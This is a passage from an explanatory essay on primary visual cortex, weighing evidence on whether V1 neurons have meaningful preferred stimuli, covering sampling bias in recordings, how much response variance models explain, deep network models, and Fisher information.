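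In *Silent Neurons*, the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic discusses a paper by Saak Ovsepian that goes further, arguing that the great majority of neurons in the intact brain are "permanently silent". Neuroskeptic is not convinced, and "permanently" is hard to justify from a recording of limited length. If a neuron fires at random with an average rate $r$, the chance that it stays silent for a time $T$ is $e^{-rT}$. Ten minutes of silence therefore rules out, at the usual 95% level, only rates above 0.005 spikes per second. A neuron just below that limit would still fire almost 300 times in a waking day, and it might fire far more in response to the right stimulus.

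The critics' argument only requires neurons to be very quiet, not completely silent, because a neuron that fires a few hundred times a day would almost never have entered the classical sample, whatever its function.

### The Allen Institute's survey

In 2019, Saskia de Vries and colleagues at the Allen Institute ran the largest test of how typical the classical cells were. They used calcium imaging to record nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while the mice viewed gratings, photographs and film clips. According to the institute's announcement, fewer than 10% of the neurons fit the textbook model. About two thirds of the others responded reliably to something, but more selectively than the model predicts. The rest, roughly 30% of all the neurons, showed some activity but did not respond reliably to anything in the experiment. De Vries thought the earlier studies were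 not mistaken, but that the cells they described are a very small fraction of the cortex.

The figure of "fewer than 10%" seems to come from a measurement of how reliably neurons responded, which Siegle and colleagues describe, rather than from a test of the standard model's equation. For each neuron, the researchers took four types of stimulus (moving gratings, stationary gratings, photographs and films) and found the condition within each type that evoked the largest average response. They then counted how often the neuron responded to repeats of that condition more strongly than its spontaneous activity would explain. Software grouped neurons with similar reliabilities, and a group counted as responsive to a type of stimulus if its average reliability was above 25%. Only about 10% of neurons belonged to groups that were responsive to all four types, and the largest class of neurons belonged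 to groups that were responsive to none.

This test is sensibly linked to the standard model, because a neuron that applies one fixed filter to every image should respond whenever its pattern appears, whether in a grating, a photograph or a film. But a neuron could fit the model exactly and still fail the test. The moving gratings, for example, had only one stripe width, 25° of visual angle per cycle, so a neuron tuned to much finer stripes might respond to a stationary grating but not to any moving one. A neuron whose responses were weak compared with its noise could fail all four tests. Nor does passing all four show that a filter and a normalization step predict how strongly the neuron responds to each image. De Vries and colleagues used models of visual responses to validate their classes, so the classification is not arbitrary, but it is still a count of which neurons respond reliably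 to which stimuli.

The survey also covered six visual areas, and the unresponsive class was larger in the areas beyond V1. The figure for V1 alone is therefore probably not as bad as the overall figure.

### Do electrodes give the same answer?

Siegle and colleagues, most of them also at the Allen Institute, repeated the classification on electrode recordings, which the institute had made under nearly identical conditions to its imaging. They compared 41,578 imaged neurons from 170 mice with 11,030 neurons from 52 mice recorded with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon shanks with hundreds of recording sites. The neurons came from V1 and four other visual areas, and all were probably excitatory.

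With the same 25% cut-off, the electrode data gave very different results from imaging. About 40% of the neurons responded reliably to all four types of stimulus, and no neurons fell into the class that responded to none. When Siegle and colleagues raised the cut-off for the electrode data to 40%, the classes became very similar to those from imaging. So the share of neurons that behave "classically" can be about 10% or 40%, depending on the instrument and the cut-off.

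To check whether the microscope was missing responses, Siegle and colleagues simulated the calcium signals it would have picked up from the spikes the electrodes recorded. The share of responsive neurons hardly changed. For the moving gratings, about 8% of neurons switched category, in roughly equal numbers each way. This points to the electrodes as the main source of the disagreement, for two reasons that the group tested separately.

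They tested the effect of missing quiet cells by discarding the least active imaged neurons. In V1, the imaging results came closest to the electrode results when only the most active 39% of neurons remained. I would not take this as confirmation of Olshausen's 40%, because the best match in the other four areas came at between 7 and 34%. Discarding the quiet neurons also increased the difference between the two methods' estimates of how sharply tuned the neurons were.

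The other reason is contamination: a spike sorter sometimes assigns one neuron's spikes to its neighbour, which can make an unresponsive cell appear to respond. A neuron cannot fire twice within about a millisecond, so if two spikes assigned to it are closer together than that, at least one came from another cell. When the group kept only the electrode recordings with no such pairs, the two methods agreed best on both responsiveness and tuning. Some of the neurons that electrode studies count as responsive may therefore be unresponsive cells that were assigned a neighbour's spikes, a bias that is not among Olshausen's three.

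Siegle and colleagues also roughly estimated how many cells their probes missed. If a probe can detect neurons up to 50 micrometres away, its average yield of 116 probable excitatory neurons implies a density of about 42,000 per cubic millimetre. Mouse visual cortex contains about 90,000, so the probes would be detecting a little under half. This fraction depends strongly on the assumed distance, because the sampled volume grows with the square of that distance. It would be 73% for a range of 40 micrometres and 32% for a range of 60. Still, even these modern probes, which record many neurons at once without experimenters searching for responsive ones, apparently miss a substantial share.

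### What imaging gets wrong

Calcium imaging exaggerates strong responses and misses weak ones, which makes neurons look more selective than their spikes are. In neurons that researchers recorded with imaging and electrodes at once, about three quarters of the tenth-of-a-second intervals that contained spikes produced no detectable calcium event under the group's standard analysis. Four spikes in quick succession, however, can produce a signal many times larger than four spikes spread over two seconds, although an electrode records four spikes in both cases. In the simulation, converting spikes to calcium signals sharpened the apparent tuning of nearly every neuron and removed most of the difference in selectivity between the methods.

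The software used to detect calcium events also affects how selective a neuron appears. For one neuron, an orientation selectivity index that runs from 0 to 1 was 0.91 with one detection method and 0.45 with another.

This affects the evidence on how often neurons approach their maximum, because Tang and colleagues used fluorescence to count responses above half the peak. If bursts inflated the peaks, some responses below half the peak in fluorescence would have been above half in spikes, and strong responses would be less rare than the count suggests. Electrode recordings are biased in the other direction, because they miss the quietest cells and blend neighbours together.

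The two methods did agree about preferred stimuli. The distributions of preferred orientation, direction, stripe width and speed (how many stripes pass a point each second) were similar, and only 14% of neurons changed their preferred speed when Siegle and colleagues converted spikes to calcium signals. Identifying a preferred stimulus requires only ranking the responses, so stretching or compressing them without changing their order doesn't affect the result. Two laboratories can therefore agree on a neuron's preferred stimulus while disagreeing about how much it responds to other stimuli.

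### Quiet mice, quiet cells and other species

Some of the Allen Institute's neurons may have been unresponsive only because the survey didn't include a stimulus that drives them. The survey used 118 photographs. If mouse neurons were as selective as Tang's monkey neurons, each responding strongly to about 1 image in 200, the chance that a given neuron would respond strongly to none of the 118 is $0.995^{118}$, or about 55%. This is only an illustration, because a neuron could pass the reliability test with responses below half its peak, and because Tang's figure may be too low. Still, a hundred or so photographs are a small sample for a very selective neuron. The Allen Institute's team evidently thought so too, since they next planned to show the mice more natural films, drawn from a ten-hour reel of nature documentaries.

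Other results also suggest that the label "unresponsive" is provisional. Most of the neurons that Yoshida and Ohki imaged in mice, and most of those that Tang and colleagues imaged in monkeys, responded to at least one natural image. If most quiet neurons turn out to have such a stimulus, the idea of a preferred stimulus would still hold, but the familiar list of preferred stimuli would need revision, because bars and gratings would describe only the neurons identified with them.

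It is also unclear how much of the mouse evidence applies to cats and primates, the animals in which the standard model was developed. Their vision is much more concentrated at the centre of gaze than that of mice, and the Allen Institute's researchers accept that mouse vision may work quite differently. Michael Buice, one of the survey's leaders, argues that the cortex performs the same kind of computation across species. Even if he is right, the proportion of cells that respond to gratings could still differ. The best remedy is to sample other species more evenly. In *Characterizing patches of primary visual cortex with minimal bias*, Spacek used dense silicon electrodes to record from as many cat V1 neurons as possible across all the layers at once. This avoids choosing cells one at a time by their response to a bar, although electrodes still cannot detect a neuron that doesn't fire.

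## How much of V1's activity is explained, and what might the rest encode?

Bruno Olshausen and David Field concluded in 2005 that as much as 85% of V1's function was still unaccounted for. In a journal article and a chapter that asks what the other 85% of V1 is doing, they raised five problems: biased sampling, the choice of stimuli, the choice of theories, the influence of other neurons, and the standard model's poor fit to responses to natural scenes.

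### Stimuli, theories and context

Most of the evidence for the standard model comes from spots, bars, gratings and random noise. These stimuli aren't enough to predict how V1 neurons respond to every image, because the neurons are nonlinear and their response to an image isn't simply the sum of their responses to its parts. Nobody can test every image either. Olshausen points out that a patch of only 8 × 8 pixels with 64 levels of grey can take $2^{384}$ forms, more than $10^{100}$. Experimenters therefore have to guess where the important nonlinearities lie. Olshausen and Field guess that natural scenes will reveal them, though other researchers prefer simple patterns because the results are easier to interpret.

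An experimenter who used only gratings would not learn that a mixture of orientations drives many neurons in mouse V1 more strongly. In *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception*, Balla, Nabbefeld and colleagues (2025) showed awake mice drifting textures that contained either a narrow range of orientations (5°) or a broad one (45°), which is closer to natural images. About 11% of V1 neurons responded to the narrow texture and 21% to the broad one. Neurons that responded to every texture also responded about 50% more strongly to the broadest. A wider range includes more neurons' preferred orientations, which could explain why more neurons responded, but orientation tuning did not explain the stronger responses. Balla and colleagues traced these to weaker suppression from the area around the receptive field.

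Part of Olshausen's complaint about theories is that the pressure to publish a tidy story encourages researchers to show where a theory works and leave out where it fails. His main example is the division of V1 cells into simple and complex. Physiologists often classify a cell by drifting a grating across its receptive field, measuring how much its firing rate rises and falls as the stripes pass, and dividing that by its average rate. Cells with ratios above 1 are classed as simple and those with ratios below 1 as complex. In large samples the ratios form two humps, which looks like good evidence for two kinds of cell.

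The firing threshold could produce the two humps by itself. In a hypothetical population, each cell's drive rises and falls smoothly with the stripes, and the cells differ only in how far their average drive lies from the threshold. These averages are spread evenly, from one fluctuation amplitude below the threshold to five above it. If a cell's drive never dips below the threshold, its ratio stays below 1. Once the threshold starts to cut off the troughs, the ratio climbs quickly towards its limit of 2. Half the cells have ratios below 0.5, 17% between 0.5 and 1, 14% between 1 and 1.5, and 19% above 1.5. The dip in the middle would suggest two types of cell, although the population is continuous.

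The definition of a simple cell also makes the simple-cell model hard to disprove. Hubel and Wiesel called a cell simple only if a map of its receptive field predicted its responses to other shapes. David Tolhurst, a physiologist who broadly defends the model, admits that, taken literally, this definition makes any cell that the map fails to predict a complex cell, so researchers are "bound to understand simple cells". *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* goes further and describes many V1 neurons as neither simple nor complex.

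Olshausen's deeper objection is that existing theories start from the data and not from the problems an animal has to solve, such as perceiving surfaces in three dimensions. He argues that despite decades of work in computer vision, nobody has managed to find even the outline of an object with filters like those of simple and complex cells. This is a fair criticism of the claim that V1 neurons detect edges in any useful sense. It is less damaging to the filter model itself, since a filter can accurately describe one early step.

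Olshausen cites three figures on the role of context in V1. The lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes, provides less than 5% of the excitatory connections onto neurons in layer 4, the layer of V1 that receives most of those signals. Its input accounts for less than 35% of a V1 neuron's response. Ongoing activity in the surrounding population can account for 80% of the variance in a single neuron's responses.

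The first two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The other inputs come largely from V1 neurons that also respond to the image, so the neuron's firing could still depend on the image alone, though in a more complicated way than through one filter. The third figure is a bigger problem for the standard model, because ongoing activity occurs regardless of the image and a model that receives only the image cannot predict it.

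### Predicting responses to natural scenes

Olshausen's fifth problem, "ecological deviance", is that the models fail under the conditions in which animals use their eyes. He and colleagues at Montana State University tested this in anaesthetized cats. They first mapped each neuron's filter with flickering noise, then played films, including *The Big Lebowski* and a film of cats. To predict the neuron's responses to a film, they passed the filter's output through a threshold and a power function, whose settings they had fitted to the responses to that same film. Even with this fitting, the predictions were poor. For the twenty neurons whose results Olshausen plots, the correlation between predicted and actual responses ranged from 0.03 to 0.79, with a median of 0.28. The explained variance, which is the square of the correlation, averaged only about 13%.

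The test was harsh in some ways. The model left out normalization and had only one filter, which suits simple cells but not complex ones. The averaged responses also contained some noise that no model could have predicted.

In the same year, *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, by Carandini, Demb and six colleagues, including Olshausen, reviewed how well models predicted the responses of neurons from the retina to the cortex. By its strict standard, we know what the visual system does when we can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli. Models met this standard less well at later stages of the visual pathway. A filter followed by a fixed nonlinearity explained 81% of the variance in one retinal cell's responses to flickering light. Models of the lateral geniculate nucleus predicted the timing of most responses to films, and their errors were mainly in the size of the responses.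 In V1, models missed whole bursts of firing and predicted bursts that did not occur.

Some of the results for V1 were better. Tolhurst describes an experiment in which he and colleagues flashed 500 photographs at anaesthetized ferrets and predicted simple cells' responses from a purely linear filter. For the best-predicted cell, the correlation was 0.73, so the filter explained about half the variance in its responses. The photograph that produced this cell's strongest response contained a light–dark border at the angle and position that its receptive field suggested, although the light and dark sides were reversed and the cell fired when the photograph disappeared. Tolhurst saw little evidence that nonlinearities change the basic features that trigger simple cells. Earlier experiments with gratings supported this, since a simple cell's receptive field predicted its best grating well, even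 though it predicted the relative sizes of its responses to other gratings poorly.

Yang Dan's group found a similar result for complex cells in cat V1. Their model described each cell with two filters, which predicted its preferred orientation to within about 4° on average. For most cells, however, the model fell far below the best achievable score when predicting responses to complex stimuli such as natural images. A model can therefore identify a neuron's preferred stimulus correctly and still explain little of its firing, so poor predictions alone do not show that the preferred stimulus is wrong.

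The most relevant figures for the 85% estimate come from Jack Gallant's group, which made the most systematic measurements in monkeys. Using films that imitated free viewing, the group found that a model with many orientations and stripe widths explained about 20% of the total variance in V1 responses. In a later analysis, a similar model explained about 40% of the variance that was not noise. The group also fitted the model separately to grating sequences and to natural images. The orientations and stripe widths that excited a neuron stayed much the same between the two, while those that inhibited it changed in complicated ways. Much of the shortfall seemed to arise because the neurons combined signals over time differently when the stimuli changed in a natural way.

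### Does the 85% estimate make sense?

Olshausen and Field multiplied two estimates to calculate how much of V1's activity is explained. They estimated that physiologists had adequately sampled about 40% of V1 neurons, and that models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the responses of neurons like these. The product is 12 to 16%, which leaves 84 to 88% unexplained.

This treats the unsampled neurons as entirely unexplained. If the sampled fraction is $f$, and the standard model explains a share $v_s$ of the variance in sampled neurons and $v_u$ in unsampled ones, the average across all neurons is

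$$E = f\,v_s + (1-f)\,v_u,$$

and Olshausen and Field's product is the special case $v_u = 0$. Nobody knew $v_u$, so zero is a reasonable way of counting what researchers had demonstrated. It is an unlikely value for what the model would actually explain if someone tested it on those neurons. With $f = 0.4$ and $v_s = 0.35$, the result depends heavily on this choice:

| Assumption about the unsampled neurons | Explained | Not explained |
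|---|---|---|
| The model explains nothing | 14% | 86% |
| The model does half as well as in sampled neurons | 25% | 75% |
| The model does equally well | 35% | 65% |
| The model explains nothing, but each neuron counts in proportion to its spikes | 27% | 73% |

The last row assumes that the unsampled neurons are the slowest-firing 60% of a population with exponentially distributed rates, so they would produce less than a quarter of all spikes. Experimenters may also have fitted their models mainly to well-behaved cells, which would make 35% too high even for the sampled neurons.

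So the calculation supports the claim that most of V1's activity was unexplained in 2005, but not a number as precise as 85%. It also doesn't measure "function", because explained variance only covers how responses depend on stimuli. A model could explain all the variance in every neuron without showing what other brain areas do with V1's output.

### How much of the unexplained variance is noise?

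Show a neuron the same image twice and it will usually fire a different number of spikes. No model that receives only the image can predict the difference. Researchers estimate this noise from repeated presentations and subtract it. If $\mathrm{Var}[r]$ is the total variance of the responses, $\sigma^2$ the average variance across repeats of the same image, and $\mathrm{MSE}$ the model's mean squared error on single presentations, then the two common scores are

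$$\text{share of total} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}[r]}, \qquad \text{share of explainable} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE} - \sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}[r] - \sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the total variance is 10, the noise is 6 and the model's error is 7.2. The model then explains 28% of the total variance and 70% of the explainable variance.

In real recordings, the noise is usually larger than the signal. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* discarded neurons for which less than 15% of the variance was explainable, yet the explainable share in the remaining 166 neurons averaged only 28.5%. It was 30.6% in a similar selection of 202 V1 neurons in *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*. Because of this noise, even a perfect model of such neurons would leave about 70% of the variance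 in their responses unexplained.

Averaging over repeats raises this ceiling. If a fraction $e$ of the single-trial variance is explainable, then after averaging $n$ presentations the explainable fraction is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)/n}.$$

With $e = 0.285$, the ceiling rises from 28.5% for one presentation to 61% for four and 80% for ten. A figure of 35% explained variance therefore means little unless one knows how many repeats the researchers averaged and whether they subtracted the noise.

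Olshausen describes the 30 to 40% as a share of "response variance" and refers to work by Gallant's group. But Gallant reports about 20% of the total variance and 40% of the explainable variance, so Olshausen's figure looks closer to the second. If so, the estimate already excludes noise, and the missing 60 to 70% reflects a failure to predict repeatable responses.

"Noise" here means only variation between repeats of the same image. Some of it may be random, but changes in alertness, posture, attention or eye position would also count. *Facemap*, a method for relating neural activity to a mouse's facial movements, uses "explainable" differently, to mean the fraction of each neuron's activity that one can predict from other neurons recorded at the same moment. That fraction was 9.4% in its visual recordings, and it includes signals that many neurons share, whether or not they relate to the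 image.

### What deep networks changed

By the late 2010s, researchers were replacing the standard model with deep networks, which pass an image through several layers of filters and nonlinearities. Some took a network already trained to recognize objects and used its inner layers to predict V1's responses. Others built digital twins by training a network from scratch on the V1 recordings.

Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*. They used calcium imaging to record 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice while showing each mouse between 32,440 and 52,868 natural images. They kept 500 images for testing and showed each up to ten times. They built models of different sizes and compared them on the same neurons.

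| Model | Explainable variance explained, mouse V1 |
|---|---|
| Gabor filters, combining a simple and a complex cell | 21% |
| Linear filtering with a nonlinearity at the output | 31% |
| Network with one layer | 61% |
| Network with two layers | 71% |
| Network with four layers | 73% |

The gain over the classical models is large, but a network with hundreds of filters per layer is hard to understand. Du and colleagues therefore removed as much as they could without losing accuracy. The first layer needed only 16 filters, most of them striped patches or spots like those in older models. The second layer needed about 320 channels when a single network had to predict every neuron, but an average of only 32 when each mouse neuron had its own small network, or "minimodel". The minimodels still explained 71% of the explainable variance. For the 166 monkey neurons described above, the minimodels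 needed an average of seven channels and explained 56%, compared with 50% for an earlier and much deeper network.

Du and colleagues conclude that V1 combines a small set of common filters in a very large number of ways. In their view, the old models had roughly the right filters but combined them too simply. They also suggest why so many combinations might be useful. When they trained two-layer networks to classify textures and objects, the first layer could stay small, but accuracy suffered unless the second layer was wide.

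These results greatly reduce one of Olshausen and Field's two shortfalls, but less conclusively than the percentages suggest. Du and colleagues tested their models only on neurons with at least 15% explainable variance, which left 14,504, about half of those recorded. Multiplying as Olshausen and Field did gives 0.49 × 0.71, or 35%. The other half showed little consistent response to these images, so the model had little to predict. They might respond well to other images, or to something that isn't visual.

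The stimuli were also easier than Olshausen and Field's. Each image appeared for about 67 milliseconds, followed by an equally long grey screen, whereas their estimate concerned scenes that change over time, which Gallant's group had found especially hard to model. An animal also sees each moment only once, so the noise in single responses matters. In the monkey data, 28.5% of the variance on single presentations was explainable, and the model explained 56% of that share, or roughly 16% of the total variance.

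Predicting V1's responses better is also different from explaining what V1 does. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Computes?* (2007) criticized the 2005 review because the debate had mostly been about how well models can predict responses and had neglected what the system computes. An exact copy of a monkey's V1 would pass Carandini and colleagues' test perfectly, but we would understand it no better than the original.

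A small model is more useful here because one can examine its parts. Du and colleagues studied how some neurons come to respond similarly to different pieces of the same texture, such as two photographs of the same kind of bark. In the minimodels, this tolerance appeared almost entirely at the last step, where the model pools over space and combines its channels, whereas the common view is that it builds up gradually, layer by layer. Physiologists could test whether the inputs to a real V1 neuron lack this tolerance. For the most tolerant neurons, the sixteen images that excited the minimodel most were also more varied, so any one of them would be a poor summary. None of this shows what the rest of the brain does with such a neuron's firing.

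### Movement and arousal

One thing the rest of V1's activity might encode is what the animal itself is doing. Whether this undermines the preferred stimulus depends on how the extra signal enters the response. Suppose the response to stimulus $s$ in bodily state $b$ is

$$r(s,b) = g(b)\,f(s) + h(b), \qquad g(b) > 0.$$

The state can then strengthen or weaken all the visual responses together (through $g$) or add firing of its own (through $h$), but the same stimulus evokes the largest response in every state, so the preferred stimulus is a correct but incomplete description. If the state changes the shape of $f$, however, the preferred stimulus may change too, in which case measuring it in one state is misleading about the others.

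In mice, the extra signals are large. Running changes activity in V1, and Carsen Stringer and colleagues reported in 2019 that small spontaneous movements of the face and body accompany activity across much of the mouse's brain, including V1. If these signals mostly add to the visual response, they leave the preferred stimulus unchanged. They would still make it harder to infer the image from one neuron, because strong firing could mean that the preferred stimulus had appeared or that the mouse had moved its whiskers.

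Movements seem to explain less of the activity in monkeys. In *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023) filmed the faces and bodies of two macaques while recording 900 neurons in V1 and nearby visual areas. The monkeys sat with their heads fixed but often fidgeted. A model that used the task, the stimulus and the movements explained 9.8% of the variance in firing over short time steps. Without the movements, it still explained 9.67%.

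Even this small effect came mostly from eye movements and blinks, which change the image on the retina and therefore V1's response. When the monkeys looked around freely, their movements improved predictions of activity by more than a very low threshold in 246 of 293 V1 neurons. When they held their gaze still, so that the experimenters knew what was on the retina, the number fell to 15. In the monkey that did an attention task, across the visual areas, attention to the receptive field had an effect about ten times larger than movement did, though attention's effect in V1 itself was modest.

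A head-fixed monkey in a chair doesn't do much, so one might suspect that movement matters more in ordinary life. Li, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active gaze behavior organizes V1 activity in freely-moving marmosets*, removed that limitation with a head-mounted eye tracker. V1 activity closely followed the visual input and the rhythm of gaze shifts, and most of the gaze-related activity vanished when there was nothing to see. In primates, then, body movement is a poor candidate for most of the unexplained activity. (The monkey results do raise the question of how much of the effect in mice also comes from changes in the retinal image.)

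Eye movements do seem to affect how V1 responds. In *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, more neurons responded, and sooner, when primates explored natural scenes with their own eye movements than when similar scenes were flashed in front of them. Differences in contrast did not explain the change. If eye movements only speed up and strengthen responses, neurons still have preferred stimuli, but most of the evidence for how V1 behaves comes from animals that were anaesthetized or staring at a fixed point.

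Arousal can change a neuron's preferred stimulus. Active states usually strengthen a mouse's visual responses without changing what its neurons prefer, but in 2022 Katrin Franke and colleagues reported an exception for colour. When mice became active, neurons in their visual cortex quickly shifted their preference towards ultraviolet light. This happened because the pupils widened, which let in more light and moved vision from the rods, the receptors for dim light, towards the cones. A label such as "prefers green" would therefore hold only while the mouse was calm, even if the neuron's connections in V1 stayed the same.

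### Inference and populations

Olshausen proposes an explanation for the unexplained activity in *What I think the other 85% is doing*. He builds on sparse coding and treats vision as inference, in which V1 works out the most plausible explanation of an ambiguous image. Neurons in his network compete because each one's input is the output of its own filter minus the activity of other neurons, with each of those neurons weighted by how much its pattern overlaps with the receiving neuron's.

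Suppose two neurons' patterns have an overlap of 0.8, where identical patterns score 1, and the image shown is exactly the first neuron's pattern. The second neuron's filter output is 0.8, so the standard model predicts a strong response. In Olshausen's network the second neuron ends up silent, because the first already accounts for the whole image. The standard model made this kind of error in the cat recordings, predicting firing that did not occur. Such competition between neurons could be widespread, since Olshausen estimates that cat V1 has about 25 times as many neurons as it needs to describe its input. But as long as firing rates cannot be negative, each of these two neurons still responds most to its own pattern. If V1 works this way, a neuron's preferred stimulus would still be correct, but it would be a poor guide to the neuron's responses to other images.

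Other proposals concern what neurons do as a group. Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, treated the responses of a group of V1 neurons to each frame of a video as a point, so the whole video traces a path. A straighter path is easier to extrapolate, which would help an animal predict what comes next. An accurate list of the neurons' preferred stimuli could still omit how straight the path is, because that depends on how all the responses change together.

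### Zhaoping's account of what V1 is for

Li Zhaoping, a neuroscientist in Tübingen, has the most developed account of V1's purpose. *What are the functions of primary visual cortex (V1)?* (Zhaoping, 2026) starts from the fact that people recognize only a tiny fraction of what reaches their eyes. Vision therefore has to choose where to look as well as recognize what is there, and Zhaoping argues that V1 helps with both.

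V1 helps guide looking by providing a map of how strongly each place in the scene attracts the gaze. According to *Primary visual cortex as a saliency map* (2014), a location's attraction depends on the highest response that any V1 neuron gives to it, compared with the highest responses to other locations. The neuron's preferred feature doesn't matter. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, uses the map to direct the eyes.

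The map arises because nearby neurons with similar preferences suppress each other. In monkeys, Knierim and Van Essen found in 1992 that surrounding a small line with a texture of other lines cut V1 responses by about a third on average. Cells sensitive to the texture's orientation nearly always fired more when the central line's orientation differed from that of the lines around it. A single tilted bar among vertical ones therefore escapes much of the suppression, evokes the highest response and attracts the eyes. On this theory, some of the context effects that the standard model misses serve to guide the eyes.

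The best evidence comes from an effect that depends on which eye sees an item, information that is almost exclusive to V1. Many V1 neurons respond to input from only one eye, whereas neurons in later areas combine input from both. Viewers cannot tell which eye an item was shown to, but if an experimenter shows one bar to the left eye and all the others to the right, the odd bar tends to attract their gaze, even when they are searching for something else. It is hard to see how an area beyond V1 could produce this effect. Zhaoping also cites recordings in which eye movements to a target were quicker when V1's initial response to it, 40 to 60 milliseconds after it appeared, was stronger.

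The evidence from brain damage is less decisive. Removing V1 in monkeys abolishes visually guided eye movements for weeks, while damage to other cortical areas alone does not. But this would also happen if V1 only passed on signals that the colliculus needed to build its own saliency map. Zhaoping acknowledges one directly contrary result. A 2017 study found saliency signals in the colliculus at about 65 milliseconds, but in V1 only at about 139. Other recordings found them much earlier in V1, and nobody has yet reconciled the two findings.

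If the theory is right, naming a neuron after its preferred stimulus is misleading about this part of its function. A "vertical cell" would draw the eyes to its location in the scene if it fired 15 spikes per second while neurons responding to other locations fired 8, but not if it fired 30 while they fired 40. The colliculus would use the strength of the firing, regardless of the cell's preference for vertical. Like the preferred-stimulus view, the theory gives the strongest responses a special role, but here "strongest" means stronger than the responses at other locations, however close the neuron is to its own maximum.

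Zhaoping proposes that, for recognition, V1 sends only part of its information onwards, and that later areas send queries back to V1 when they need more, mainly about the centre of gaze. An illusion made of pairs of dots illustrates the idea. A neuron that prefers horizontal patterns responds to two dots side by side if both are black or both are white. It also responds to a black dot directly above or below a white one, because the two dots fall on the parts of its receptive field that prefer dark and light.

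Suppose that later areas receive only this neuron's response, and that the three pairs are equally common and drive it equally well. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a horizontal pair is then two thirds, so the best guess is "horizontal" even when the pair is vertical. People make this mistake, but only away from the centre of gaze. Zhaoping argues that at the centre, later areas check the responses of other V1 neurons, which should be active if the dots match in colour. When those neurons don't respond, later areas can rule out the horizontal pairs.

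The neuron in this example does prefer horizontal orientations, but a later area that took its firing to mean "horizontal" would be wrong whenever a black and a white dot lined up vertically. This is a problem for Barlow's idea that strong firing means near-certainty about one feature. Feedback leaves preferred stimuli unchanged if a query only collects existing responses, but if the query changes the neurons' firing as recognition proceeds, a preferred stimulus measured from the first burst of spikes may not apply to later ones.

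Anatomy offers some support, since feedback connections to V1 in marmosets are about ten times denser in the part that represents the centre of gaze. But seven of the predictions Zhaoping lists are still untested, and neither the map nor the queries comes with an estimate of how much of V1's unexplained variance it would account for. To find out, researchers would need to record V1 while animals choose where to look. Zhaoping (2026), in *Vision as looking and seeing through a bottleneck*, calls for such experiments, with precise eye tracking and no forced fixation.

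## Is a neuron most informative at its peak?

Even if the standard model described a neuron perfectly, the neuron's strongest response might not be its most useful one. Which response is most useful depends on the task. In a detection task, an observer has to say whether a stimulus is present, while fine discrimination requires telling two very similar stimuli apart.

The invented cell that prefers 40° is best at detecting a grating at that angle. But it cannot tell gratings at 30° and 50° apart, because both evoke 34 spikes per second. It responds differently to gratings at 50° and 60°, with 34 and 18 spikes per second, even though they are only half as far apart.

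### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how well a response distinguishes a stimulus from very similar ones. It is high where a small change in the stimulus changes the response a lot relative to the noise.

Physiologists often assume that spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Menke (2026), in *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information*, works through this case step by step. If stimulus $s$ evokes $f(s)$ spikes on average, the log-probability of counting $r$ spikes is

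$$\ell = r\log f(s) - f(s) - \log r!, \qquad \frac{d\ell}{ds} = \left(\frac{r}{f}-1\right)f'(s).$$

Fisher information is the average curvature of $\ell$, with its sign reversed. Differentiating once more and averaging over trials removes every term but one, because the average of $r$ is $f$. If $f$ is a rate in spikes per second and the observer counts for $T$ seconds, the result is

$$J(s) = T\,\frac{f'(s)^2}{f(s)},$$

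the squared slope of the tuning curve divided by the rate, times the counting time. The smallest difference that an observer can reliably detect is then at least $C/\sqrt{J}$, as Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*. The constant $C$ depends on how one defines "reliably". With $C = 1$, the average counts for the two stimuli differ by one standard deviation of the noise, and an observer who sees both in turn can say which was which about 76% of the time.

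A smooth tuning curve has zero slope at its peak, so the Fisher information there is also zero. Yarrow and Seriès (2015) warn in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* that the term "preferred stimulus" is therefore an unreliable guide to what a neuron contributes.

To see where the information is highest, suppose the tuning curve is Gaussian, with a peak rate $A$, a width $w$ and no background firing. At a distance $x$ from the peak,

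$$f(x) = A\,e^{-x^2/2w^2}, \qquad J(x) = T A\,\frac{x^2}{w^4}\,e^{-x^2/2w^2}.$$

$J$ is greatest at $x = \pm\sqrt{2}\,w$, where the cell fires at $1/e$, or 37%, of its maximum rate. Here are the values for a peak of 50 spikes per second, a width of 20° and one second of firing.

| Distance from the peak | Rate (spikes per second) | Fisher information (per square degree) | Best possible threshold |
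|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50 | 0 | none |
| 10° | 44 | 0.028 | 6.0° |
| 20° | 30 | 0.076 | 3.6° |
| 28.3° | 18 | 0.092 | 3.3° |
| 40° | 7 | 0.068 | 3.8° |
| 60° | 0.6 | 0.013 | 8.9° |

The curve is steepest 20° from the peak, but the cell discriminates best farther out because its firing is less noisy at lower rates. Background firing reduces this advantage. Adding 5 spikes per second at every orientation moves the best point in to 26° and raises the threshold to 3.7°. In both cases the cell discriminates best at a moderate rate, which under Barlow's doctrine would indicate only uncertainty about whether its trigger feature was present.

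### Why noise can move the best stimulus to the peak

Fisher information compares a stimulus only with its immediate neighbours. An animal often has to work out which of many different stimuli it is looking at, and then the peak can matter more. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, measured this with a quantity called stimulus-specific information:

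$$i(r) = H(\Theta) - H(\Theta \mid r), \qquad \text{SSI}(\theta) = \sum_r p(r \mid \theta)\, i(r).$$

$H(\Theta)$ is the uncertainty about the stimulus, in bits, before the response, and $H(\Theta \mid r)$ is the uncertainty left after a response $r$. Their difference measures how informative that response is. The average of this difference over the responses that stimulus $\theta$ evokes measures how well the neuron encodes $\theta$.

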